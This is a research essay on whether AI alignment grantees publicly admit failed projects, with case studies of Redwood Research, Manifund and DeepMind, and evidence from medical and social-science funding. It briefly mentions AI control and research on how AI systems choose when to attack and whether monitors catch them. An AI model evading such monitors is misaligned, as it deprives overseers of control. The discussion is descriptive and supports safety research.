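Redwood thanked four people for detailed feedback on the postmortem. They included Habryka, the early critic, and Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

He was also the chief executive who sat on Redwood's board, as Omega later pointed out. In the 2021 question session, Redwood named him as one of its three directors. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* list him as treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and as a director until November 2023. So one of the heads of Redwood's main funder helped oversee Redwood and commented on its account of the failure before the public saw it.

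| Date | What Redwood disclosed | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Described the project and how Redwood's work might fail | $9.42 million from Open Philanthropy in four grants |
| May 2022 | Paper and favourable blog post | |
| August 2022 | | $10.7 million over 18 months from Open Philanthropy |
| September 2022 | Postmortem | |
| 2023 | | $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | | $22,000 in total revenue |
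| 2026 | | More than $70 million from Coefficient Giving |

Karnofsky may have encouraged the team to be frank. He had been arguing since 2012 that philanthropists should discuss failures in public, and a grantee would probably be reassured if the head of its funder read a draft like this one and did not object. The failure also reflected on the board, because Paul Christiano, another director, had proposed the project. Directors who cared mainly about their own reputations would therefore have had a reason to keep the postmortem vague.

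However, Redwood did not say what Karnofsky's comments were, so he might have asked for more self-criticism or for less. Ziegler and colleagues had also thanked him for reading a draft of their paper, but Redwood still published an overly positive post about it.

Redwood may have felt safe admitting the failure. It had received $10.7 million the month before, enough to last until about February 2024 if it spent the money on schedule. It also had little to gain by hiding the failure from Open Philanthropy, because a director would presumably hear how the main project was going.

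Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because a board member from the funder could both reassure the team and make it pointless to hide anything from the funder. A better test would be a group that depended as heavily on one funder, had nobody from that funder on its board, and was waiting to hear whether its funding would be renewed.

Open Philanthropy gave no reasons in its short page about the grant, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew by August that the filter was weak. If it did, it awarded $10.7 million to a group whose main project had just disappointed, which is good evidence that it tolerated the failure. If it knew only what Redwood had published in May, it relied on the rosier account.

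### Redwood's funding after the postmortem

Redwood did get its next grant: Open Philanthropy recommended $5.3 million in 2023, again for general support. Redwood's case is public and could reassure other grantees, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving seems to have used it that way.

A nervous grantee who knew only the following facts might instead conclude that the postmortem had badly hurt Redwood. The new grant was about half the size of the one before. Redwood's total revenue fell from $12.0 million in 2022 to $10.0 million in 2023, and then to almost nothing in 2024. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, left in June 2023, and several colleagues left that year too.

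Much of the fall has a less worrying explanation. Redwood had been running Constellation, the shared office, as well as doing research. Redwood's first chief executive, Nate Thomas, now runs Constellation, and Redwood's own spending dropped from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. Redwood began 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets, so it could cover that year's costs without a new grant. Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for the size of the 2023 grant or say how long it was meant to last, so it may also have lost some confidence in Redwood.

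Redwood depended more clearly on Open Philanthropy, whose three awards to it between 2021 and 2023 total $25.4 million. That is about 72% of the $35.3 million in contributions Redwood reported in its tax filings for those years, though some of the money may have arrived in a different year from the award.

Redwood's later success came from a different line of research, AI control, which is now its main focus. AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, for example by monitoring what they do. AI companies and other researchers have built on this work, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant provides about 12 times as much a year as Redwood spent in 2024. A hits-based funder would hope to see a failed project followed by a much more successful one. It would have had the same reason to fund the later work if Redwood had never written the postmortem.

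### Candor with the next grant already secured

When MIRI and Redwood announced their failures, MIRI had about a year left on its grant and Redwood about 17 months, so both could hope to have better results before a funder reconsidered them. Their cases show that a group can depend heavily on one funder and still publicly admit a major failure. They are much weaker evidence about what a group would do if its grant ran out next month.

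Both groups were also unusually well connected. Open Philanthropy knew their leaders and had funded each group more than once. A new team of three, with one grant and no other record, would take a larger risk by publishing the same kind of account.

These two examples are also not fully independent. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founding leaders, had done research at MIRI for two years, and MIRI helped set up the shared office that Redwood used. Both groups wrote for readers who admire people for admitting mistakes. One such reader, looking back at Redwood's postmortem, praised the team for saying "oops" and moving on, and thought they had not made a similar error since. Such approval may matter to researchers as much as a funder's attitude does, and a group with different readers might not get it.

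The effect of candor on MIRI's and Redwood's later funding is even harder to work out, because MIRI changed its line of work, Redwood found a more successful research area, and total funding for AI safety grew enormously. Isolating that effect would require comparing them with similar groups that failed at about the same time and kept quiet, but outsiders can't easily identify such groups.

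## Which failures are written up, and what else keeps the others unwritten?

MIRI and Redwood each published an account of a failure, but nobody knows how many alignment projects have failed without one. If ten large projects have failed since 2020, those two accounts cover a fifth of them, but if 200 have, they cover only 1%. A search can turn up a postmortem, but a project that ended quietly may have left nothing online except its grant announcement.

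Anyone measuring candor would have to start from a list of funded projects, find out how each one went, and check what the grantees said about it. One evaluator has done roughly the first half of this for a set of grants that included alignment work.

### Grading 23 grants from public evidence

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and compared the results with what one might have hoped for. He consulted few other people, partly to see how much an outsider could learn. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

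| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Six grants were clearly disappointing, and there was too little evidence to judge another six, so the disappointing share is between 26% and 52%. The six unjudged grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, and made up more than a third of the money.

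Sempere was at first inclined to assume that projects with no trace online had failed. After following up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. His "very little information" row would therefore include both grantees who kept quiet about a failure and grantees who never posted a decent result. He also didn't record whether the grantees he marked down had publicly admitted that their projects fell short, so his review gives a rough failure rate for the fund but not the share of failures that grantees disclosed.

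He wrote an assessment of every grant he graded and showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, but decided not to publish the full set. He thought that most of the grantees who failed had taken sensible risks, and that a bad public review could upset them or lead other people to treat them poorly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistaken one could badly harm the person assessed. He published two favourable assessments as examples, one of Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment and one of a community centre in Moscow.

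Some grantees can't appear in a public review. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *December 2021* that 2 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 34 grantees that autumn had asked it not to publish anything about their grants. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 52 out of 327, or 16%, in *April 2023*. These requests are poor evidence that people were hiding failures, because the fund's reports mostly explain why it made a grant, often before anyone has results. But an outsider who repeated Sempere's exercise would now have to leave out many more grants.

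Nobody seems to have published a review that grades a whole set of AI safety grants by outcome. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and also gives out money through Manifund, wrote in a comment there that he knew of very little public analysis of AI safety organisations' impact. He was partly funding a project to do some, and suspected it would be hard. *GiveWell for AI safety*, an attempt to advise donors on which groups to support, reports that Open Philanthropy and Longview had published too little of their reasoning for its author to follow their decisions.

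The closest thing to a later review came from Manifund itself in 2025. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three favourite grants by Manifund's regrantors (its individual grantmakers) and three that he thought suited the regranting programme less well. None of the latter three was a failed research project. One paid for a test that Epoch AI was keeping confidential, and another for a website that had launched two weeks earlier. Though the criticism was mild, a colleague added a note saying that Manifund was grateful for all three recommendations and wasn't calling the grants bad, and Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor behind the website, disputed its inclusion. Funders that publish frank reviews evidently also have relationships to protect.

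Richardson's favourites included the first funding for Timaeus. He wrote that success meant finding out whether its research agenda was viable, so a clear "no" would in principle have counted. But in the application, which Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* quoted in 2023, the applicants expected six months of work to "confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". Applicants have to sound confident to get money, which can make an honest negative answer look like a broken promise later. Richardson thought the agenda did turn out to be viable.

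### What Manifund's grant pages show

Manifund's rules should make failures easier to count than they are elsewhere. Manifund publishes who made and received each grant, the amount, a project description and the regrantor's reasons. Applicants describe how their project might fail, and recipients can later report results on the same page. Manifund suggests that people go to other funders for grants unsuited to publication, so its grantees are probably more comfortable with publicity than most.

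Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, received $32,000 in 2025 for three months of work on measuring dangerous AI capabilities. He posted a closing report on the grant's Manifund page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, describing what he had published and roughly what it had cost. The main output was a study of the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete, based on the work of ten security professionals. He also wrote that an earlier line of research, on how AI systems choose when to attack and how well monitors catch them, "did not eventuate into a finished product".

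This is more than most funders disclose on their websites about a small grant. But Peters didn't explain what had stopped the earlier research, which is what another researcher would need to know. By the time he wrote this, his new organisation, Lyptus Research, had already obtained further funding, so the admission could not have lost him that grant.

Other reports contain less. On the Manifund page for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, the entry for results and major changes reads in full: "General support and hiring two ML researchers." It is easier to be frank about failures that may never happen, and the same page discusses at some length how SaferAI's junior leadership might struggle to coordinate its projects.

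Public pages also help grantees raise money from other funders, but those funders would see a bad closing report too. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus told Richardson that other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why, and that this built credibility for a new idea.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the programme had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, for a total of $5.1 million. The page doesn't list outcomes, so it doesn't show how many recipients filed a closing report or admitted a failure. Someone could count these by reading each project page, but nobody seems to have done so.

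An early batch of grants shows how quickly less prominent projects drop out of view. In the summer of 2023 Manifund announced eight AI safety grants in one newsletter. Four of them reappear in its 2026 list of successes: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Joseph Bloom's interpretability research and the interpretability website Neuronpedia. The other four do not:

- $60,000 for a theoretical paper on agency and disempowerment
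- $30,000 for research on steering AI models by changing their internal activity
- $10,000 for five hackathons
- $6,000 for a project called Alignment is Hard

These four did not necessarily fail. Independent donors had paid for the last one, so it would not have belonged on a list of regrantors' successes anyway. Apart Research, the group behind the hackathons, received another $115,000 from regrantors in 2025. But anyone who relied on the 2026 list would learn nothing about the other two.

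Manifund calculated that its early stake in Timaeus, valued like shares in a startup, would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it gives as the programme's entire budget to date. By this arithmetic, the programme would have paid for itself even if every other project had failed, so Manifund did not need to follow up the others to make its case to donors.

### Coordinal's postmortem

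One group backed by Manifund's regrantors, Coordinal Research, did publish a long account of its failure. It wanted to automate AI safety research with a system that would take a researcher's description of an experiment, write and run the code, and return a report. In April 2025 two regrantors gave it $15,000, according to Manifund, and a private funder then invested $125,000. It also applied to larger grantmakers but received no funding from them.

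Ronak Mehta parted with his co-founder in October 2025 and with a second one in January 2026, then made a final push on his own. He raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the testing organisation METR, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000. But in mid-February a friend tried the app Mehta was building for other researchers and couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out, and decided to stop unless someone funded him.

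Mehta had been talking since December to Coefficient Giving, which was interested in a budget for automatically replicating research. He asked for $1 million for one year. Coefficient Giving declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience, and Mehta then published his postmortem.

He wrote that he had tried to do three jobs at once, had shown his work to almost nobody and had waited six to ten months too long to pursue results that outsiders could judge. He also admitted that ego had stopped him from making up the estimates of risk reduction that might have persuaded funders. This reflects badly on the funders too, and he criticised them directly, complaining that safety nonprofits have in effect one big funder to convince and that applicants can wait six months without hearing anything. He suspected that small grants may do more harm than good, because they keep people trying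 without giving them enough to succeed.

Coordinal Research's original pitch listed four ways the project might fail: AI systems might not be good enough yet, computing might cost too much, researchers might not want the tools, and the tools might speed up dangerous AI development. Only the third resembles what Mehta described a year later, and even there the friend's problem was that the app was confusing. The list didn't include AI companies building similar tools into their own products, or the founders splitting up, so although it was honest, it couldn't replace a later account of what went wrong. Coordinal was also confident in the pitch that it would persuade other grantmakers within three months.

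Mehta had no application pending when he published, and MIRI, Redwood and Peters had all secured more money before they admitted their failures. So none of the four was awaiting an imminent funding decision. This would fit with people avoiding publishing bad news just before a funder decides, but people may also wait until a project is over so that they can give a complete account. Dates could help separate the two explanations. If fear of losing funding matters, groups that learn of a failure shortly before a renewal decision should wait longer to publish than groups with no decision due.

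Mehta wasn't completely independent of funders either. He left Coordinal dormant instead of closing it, and was still looking for work on the same problems, so he might need Coefficient Giving again. He criticised the funding system anyway. He chose to leave out why he and his co-founders had split, and he showed both of them the text before posting it. Consideration for colleagues seems to have limited his candor more than fear of a funder did.

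### A negative result from researchers on salaries

Researchers at AI companies don't need philanthropic grants, so they offer a comparison with those who do. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a method they had invested heavily in performed poorly on a practical task.

The method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a language model's internal activity using a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each component would match a concept a person could understand, such as a request for something harmful. The DeepMind team had already released a large collection of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

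The team tested whether the components could help detect harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data. It compared them with linear probes, a much simpler method that learns from labelled examples how to weight a model's raw internal activity. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to a Gemma model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Many of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training), and those in the test did not appear in the training data. The test also included harmless requests built around harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

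The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder component couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help the team notice irrelevant formatting differences between its harmful and harmless training prompts. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

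Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But other groups had found similar problems, so the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders less priority. They stressed that the method wasn't useless, and speculated that their field had invested too much in it. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider shift by the team towards research it could test on practical tasks.

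The team's candor is a good example of what researchers can do when no grant is at stake, but it doesn't show that their salaries were the reason. A company, like a funder, can cut a team whose method disappoints. These researchers could drop the method and keep their jobs, whereas a small nonprofit built around one method might have to close. They also had good news to report, because linear probes, which take little compute, had worked far better than they expected. And nobody outside Google DeepMind knows how many of its failed projects remain unpublished, so here too the share of failures that get published is unknown.

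The team also had an easy way to publish these results. It posted them as informal notes because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had used the same format in 2024 for early findings, replications and negative results that didn't yet meet its bar for a paper. Having a regular place to publish modest results may have mattered as much as a secure salary.

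Researchers with closer ties to philanthropic money published a similar finding. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives could match several apparent benefits of sparse autoencoders. MATS, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, lists the paper among its fellows' work. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, described the results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

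This isn't a clean comparison between grantees and employees, since two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post. Publishing a test of a popular method is also less risky than admitting that one's own project failed, because the test still succeeds if the method turns out not to work.

### Other reasons to leave a failure unwritten

Writing takes time that a grant may not cover. If Omega was right that a write-up takes 10–20% of a project's time, a three-month project needs between one and three more weeks, often after the money has run out. Some of the grantees Sempere followed up had produced work without publishing it, which suggests that failures aren't the only work left unwritten. A lack of time should affect modest successes about as much as failures, so if a funder's private records showed that grantees wrote up a far smaller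 share of their failures, something else would have to explain the gap. A funder could also pay randomly chosen grantees for two extra weeks of writing. If this produced many more postmortems, time was probably the main obstacle.

Other groups may not know whether they have failed. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental problems from fixable ones. Even clear numbers can be disputed. One researcher argued that the experiments on sparse autoencoders had tested a broader idea, that detectors work better on new data when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and so shouldn't count against autoencoders in particular. What a group says in private would help distinguish doubt from fear of the funder. If it tells colleagues that a method is dead but tells its grant investigator that the work is promising, it is probably worried about the funder.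 If it tells the investigator the method is dead too, and only the public hears nothing, then neither doubt nor fear of that funder explains much of the silence.

Some groups have a policy of keeping research secret for safety reasons, as MIRI's case shows. But such a policy should hide successes at least as often as failures, because a technique that works is usually more useful to someone who would misuse it. A group worried only about misuse can still announce that a project has ended, as MIRI did, or show the details to a few trusted researchers. Readers should be suspicious of a group that publishes the successes from a line of research but says the failures are too dangerous to discuss.

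Concern about what colleagues will think is harder to separate from fear of the funder, because grant investigators ask those colleagues for their opinions. Sempere withheld his assessments partly because other people might treat the grantees badly, and Omega's criticism of Redwood shows that this can happen even to a group that has admitted its failure. A funder could test which worry is larger by collecting reports of failed projects and publishing them without identifying details, so that only the funder would know whose projects had failed. If grantees then disclosed many more failures, their colleagues' opinions had probably been the larger worry.

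Conferences and journals may prefer positive findings, but they don't refuse all negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading venues. Smith and colleagues decided for themselves that their results didn't suit a paper, and they didn't report any rejection. Anyone can post a negative result online, though a post may count for less in an academic career. If venues were the main obstacle, the failures missing from conferences should turn up as blog posts, especially from groups whose staff don't want academic jobs. Failures that appear in neither place need another explanation. Researchers in other sciences can look for missing results by checking publications against lists of registered studies, but alignment research has no such list.

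These causes can also add up. The earlier worked example assumed that a group values candor at a tenth of its grant. Suppose the unpaid time to write a postmortem costs the group 0.08 of the grant, and the expected loss of future funding is another 0.05. The total of 0.13 is more than the 0.10 it gains, so it stays silent. If the funder paid for the writing, the total would fall to 0.05, and if the group stopped fearing for its funding, it would fall to 0.08. The group would publish in either case, so a postmortem that appears once the funder pays for the writing doesn't prove that the group was never afraid of losing funding.

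## What does research on science funding show about biased reporting?

Medical and social scientists have been able to measure how often disappointing results go unreported because some of their funders keep a list of studies and what each one set out to test. Some sponsors want a particular answer, as a drug company does when it pays for a trial of its own drug. Others gain nothing from either answer, but the researcher may still make the work look better than it is in the hope of another grant.

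Most alignment grantees have sponsors with no commercial interest in the results, so studies of publicly funded researchers are a closer match than the better-known research on drug companies.

### Companies that pay for trials of their own products

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

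The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. They did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The bias may enter earlier, for example when a company chooses to test its treatment against a weak rival. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they have good reason to think will succeed, which would make some of the favourable results genuine.

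Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies were 17% less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own data, based on the six papers that checked this. Someone who read only the conclusions would get too favorable an impression of the results, much as readers of Redwood's first post about its injury filter did.

Sharing a trial's cost with another funder may slightly reduce biased reporting. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials that industry funded alone and 80% of the 106 that also had other funders. However, outside funders may prefer to join trials with a less certain outcome, and trials that find a useful new drug are more likely to be highly cited and so to be included in this sample.

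### Funders that tried to suppress findings

A funder with no product to sell can still dislike a result. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published trials of interventions targeting diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking, or alcohol and drug use. It identified 208 trials through Cochrane reviews and received replies for 104. The survey asked whether the trial's funder had done any of seven things, and 18 of the 98 researchers who answered reported at least one.

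| What the funder did | Authors reporting it | Of these, funded by a government body other than a research agency |
|---|---|---|
| Was reluctant to see unfavourable results published | 9 | 6 |
| Asked for changes to the conclusions | 6 | 3 |
| Delayed reporting until a better time | 5 | 2 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 | 1 |
| Asked the author to leave out unfavourable findings | 3 | 2 |
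| Discouraged presenting the results to interested groups | 3 | 1 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis | 2 | 1 |

Authors reported interference in 28% of trials funded by bodies such as ministries and local councils, which may have their own policies to defend, and in 19% of those funded by government agencies that exist only to fund research. No author funded solely by industry or solely by philanthropy reported any. Times Higher Education's *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* (2021) opened by stating that government agencies were far more inclined to bury findings than companies or philanthropic organisations. It reported that McCrabb said she was surprised that only government funders were involved.

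McCrabb and colleagues found no strong association between suppression and type of funder, but their survey is too small to support that comparison. Their percentages imply that only about six of the roughly 74 trials they compared were funded by industry alone or philanthropy alone. Even if one in five of those funders interfered, there would be no reports of interference from six trials about a quarter of the time.

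The overall rate of 18% is also uncertain. It would be 9% if none of the authors who did not reply had experienced suppression, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues found authors to survey through published papers, so they missed any trial whose funder had blocked publication completely.

In a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of government employees and 30% of industry employees reported suppression, compared with 5% of university employees. Much of the suppression concerned internal communication and contact with the media, which employers were often in a position to restrict. Researchers at small alignment nonprofits lack a university's protection, though they also have no government department above them.

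### British evaluators and the next contract

Sometimes a sponsor wants good news and the researcher wants more work from the sponsor. Vaganay (2016), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations*, examined this situation in Britain, where ministries usually hire outside organisations to evaluate their policies. He began with 233 evaluations of pilot schemes from 1997 to 2010 and selected 13 reports on schemes that had not produced a statistically significant improvement in their main outcome.

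Vaganay looked for seven kinds of spin, meaning presentation that makes a result seem better than it is. For example, an evaluator might search for a subgroup that the scheme seemed to help, or present a secondary result as the main one. All 13 reports contained at least one kind of spin. Some of these choices can have innocent explanations, and Vaganay described his findings as a risk of bias.

He suggested that evaluators might want to reward a ministry for giving them a contract and to improve their chances of winning the next. He also cited a survey of academics who had done commissioned research for the British government. More than half had been asked to make significant changes to their draft reports, either to the interpretation of the findings or to the weight given to them.

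Vaganay found slightly less spin in reports on reforms with senior backers, although there should have been more if political commitment were its main cause. The difference could easily be chance in a sample of 13, and he had no evaluations from independent sponsors for comparison. We therefore can't determine from his study how much of the spin came from the ministries and how much from evaluators hoping for another contract.

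### Selective reporting with public money

In 2002 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, Canada's main federal funder of health research, reviewed how its grantees had reported their trials. It had approved the trials between 1990 and 1998 after competitive peer review. The reviewers compared what each team planned to measure, according to its original protocol, with what it later published. They could do this for 48 trials, which had a total of 1,402 outcomes.

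In a typical trial, 31% of the outcomes that measured benefit and 59% of those that measured harm lacked the detail other researchers would need to combine them with results from elsewhere. The odds of full reporting were 2.7 times as high for statistically significant benefits as for other results (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.0). For example, a trial with this odds ratio would fully report 73% of its significant results if it fully reported 50% of the rest.

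In 19 of the 48 trials, the main outcomes in the publication differed from those in the protocol, and no publication mentioned the change. The changes favoured only significant results in nine trials, only non-significant results in four, and some of each in five. The direction was unclear in the remaining trial.

Industry had helped pay for 20 of the 48 trials, which allows a rough comparison by type of funding. The odds ratio was 3.4 for trials with industry money and 2.3 for trials with public money alone, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. Main outcomes had changed in 35% of the trials with industry money and 43% of the others. Selective reporting was therefore common even without industry funding.

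The most common reasons investigators gave for leaving out measures of benefit were that the results lacked clinical importance or statistical significance. An investigator could act on either reason without being worried about their next grant. But one who was worried might not say so in a review that the funder had set up.

The investigators' answers were unreliable. Of the 35 who replied to the first questionnaire, 28 said they had no unreported outcomes, although the reviewers had found some by reading the protocols. Some investigators may have forgotten what they had planned years earlier. Anyone who surveys alignment researchers about what they leave out will need to check the answers against documents written before the results came in.

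Later trials had similar problems. *COMPare* (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and gave any result for only 55% of their planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

The Canadian review could compare protocols only with existing papers. Counting the studies that never led to a paper requires a complete list of what a funder supported. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers compete to have TESS run their survey experiments on representative samples of American adults.

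This list is unusually good for measuring missing results. Every experiment had passed peer review and had a large enough sample to detect a reasonable effect, so poor design probably doesn't explain most of the null results. Franco and colleagues followed 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers online and emailed the researchers who ran the more than 100 studies for which they found nothing. They classed a result as strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if it supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

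| Result | Share of experiments | Share of these published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41% | About 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | About 50% |
| Null | 22% | 20% |

Most of the gap in publication between null and strong results arose before any journal saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, but they wrote up nearly all of the strong ones. Once a paper existed, the result made little difference. Calculating from the study's percentages, about 57% of the written-up null results appeared in print, compared with roughly 63% of the strong ones.

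Journals may still have had an influence, because researchers guess what editors will want. Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting themselves. Nine had given the work lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. These two did more damage than the researchers who published nothing, because readers saw the evidence for the hypothesis but not the better test that had failed to support it.

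None of these explanations involved TESS or any other funder, so researchers left most of their null results unwritten even without pressure from a sponsor. But TESS only runs experiments for researchers, who usually have jobs elsewhere, while a grant to an alignment nonprofit may pay the salaries of its entire staff. Researchers with more at stake might leave out more of their null results, though they might also have to account to their funder for every project.

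### Overselling in grant applications

Some researchers mislead funders before they have any results. Research councils in Britain and Australia required applicants to describe how their work might benefit people outside universities. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) draws on the reflections of 50 academics in the two countries on how they and their colleagues wrote these descriptions.

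Some academics called the predictions illusions or made-up stories. In Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism* (2016), a shorter account of the research, a British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another professor didn't believe their own prediction but thought it would help get the money. An Australian professor said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their department.

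The British research councils had told applicants that the quality of the research came first, and that those who could see no route to wider benefits should use the space on the form to explain why. Many academics evidently didn't rely on this. Some assessors said that impact was not a deciding factor, while others said it was. Applicants who couldn't tell which kind of assessor they would get had good reason to predict benefits anyway. Grantees may be just as reluctant to rely on a funder's statement that failure is acceptable, even if it is sincere.

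Not everyone thought the exaggeration was serious. One lecturer said that telling a good story about where research might lead took imagination and was not lying. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a small number of applications went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could recognise implausible claims. The interviews can't show how common exaggeration was, because Chubb and Watermeyer didn't compare the predictions with what later happened. Watermeyer (2020) noted in *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?* that Britain's national research funding agency was planning to drop these statements by January 2020.

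### Are reports to funders franker than published papers?

Testing whether grantees tell funders more than they publish would require comparing their private reports to the funder with their published papers, preferably alongside an independent assessment of how the project went. Very few studies come close to this, and none appears to compare all three, which is the main gap in the evidence.

The best data come from health funders that publish their grantees' final reports. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme does so in its own journal. *Avoiding waste of research resource* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) found that 582 of the programme's 628 projects (93%) had published a final report. Another 19 were expected to, 13 had stopped early, and 12 had submitted a report that did not lead to publication.

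The Canadian trials had a much lower publication rate, with 57 of 105 randomised trials still unpublished when the reviewers looked. But 40 of the 50 investigators who gave a reason said the trial was still running or they had a paper in preparation or under review. Only one cited a rejection, and one cited a lack of statistically significant results. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Turner and colleagues counted only projects whose reports were already due.

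A final report can also leave things out. *Clinical trial metadata* (Raftery, Young and Stanton, 2015) compared the plans for the British programme's trials with the published reports. In 27 of the 122 trials with data, the number of main outcomes differed from the plan. Teams had planned 201 main outcomes in total and reported 228. Adding outcomes gives a team more chances to find a favourable result by luck. These counts miss any team that replaced one main outcome with another.

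The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American health research funder, provides the closest comparison between what grantees told their funder and what they told other scientists. By law, PCORI has to get outside experts to review grantees' final reports, and then has to publish the reports whatever the results. It asks reviewers to check for "transparency, completeness and candor", because some authors describe only the findings that show their work in the best light.

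Reviewers or PCORI's editors commented on spin in 55 of 64 draft reports (86%). In 46 of the 55, they objected to biased reporting, typically because the draft emphasised statistically significant results over the ones the researchers had planned to examine. PCORI's grantees made their results look better than they were even though they knew reviewers would read the drafts closely. Of the 55 teams, 38 made changes to address the comments, nine defended what they had written, and eight left at least some of the comments unanswered.

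Two assessors then looked for the same spin in journal articles about the same projects. They found it in 27 (61%) of the 44 articles to which the comments could have applied. The share was 63% among articles accepted before the authors received the comments and 58% among those accepted afterwards. Some authors removed a misleading claim from the report to their funder but still published the claim in a journal.

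This may be less cynical than it sounds, because an article accepted after the comments arrived could have been submitted before then, and different colleagues may have written the two documents. The assessors also found two cases in which PCORI's own review had encouraged spin. Still, better reporting to the funder did not lead to noticeably better papers.

PCORI's reports were always going to be public, so its data don't show what grantees tell a funder in confidence. Coefficient Giving could help show this by letting an outside researcher compare its notes from check-ins with the papers and posts that followed. It would need grantees' consent, and those with something to hide might refuse, but the researcher could at least report how many did.

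### Which findings apply to alignment research?

Many null results in alignment research probably never get written up either. Busy people in any field lose interest in unsuccessful projects, but alignment researchers often post results online, so they have less reason to worry about what journals will accept.

The TESS figures also offer a rough benchmark. Suppose that 70 of 100 alignment projects fail, and that researchers publish failures and successes at the TESS rates for null and strong results. Then 14 failures and 18 successes would appear, so 44% of the published projects would be failures. If the actual share of failures were 5%, fear of funders would be one possible reason, along with others discussed earlier, such as secrecy and lack of time. But nobody has made this count, and alignment projects often lack results as clear as those of a survey experiment.

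Selective reporting within an alignment paper would be harder to detect than it was in the Canadian trials. Suppose a team tests a way of monitoring AI systems on five tasks and describes only the three where it worked. Unless the team listed all five in advance, an outsider won't know that two are missing. Alignment research has no equivalent of a trial registry. The nearest substitute is the grant investigator's predictions, which are usually private.

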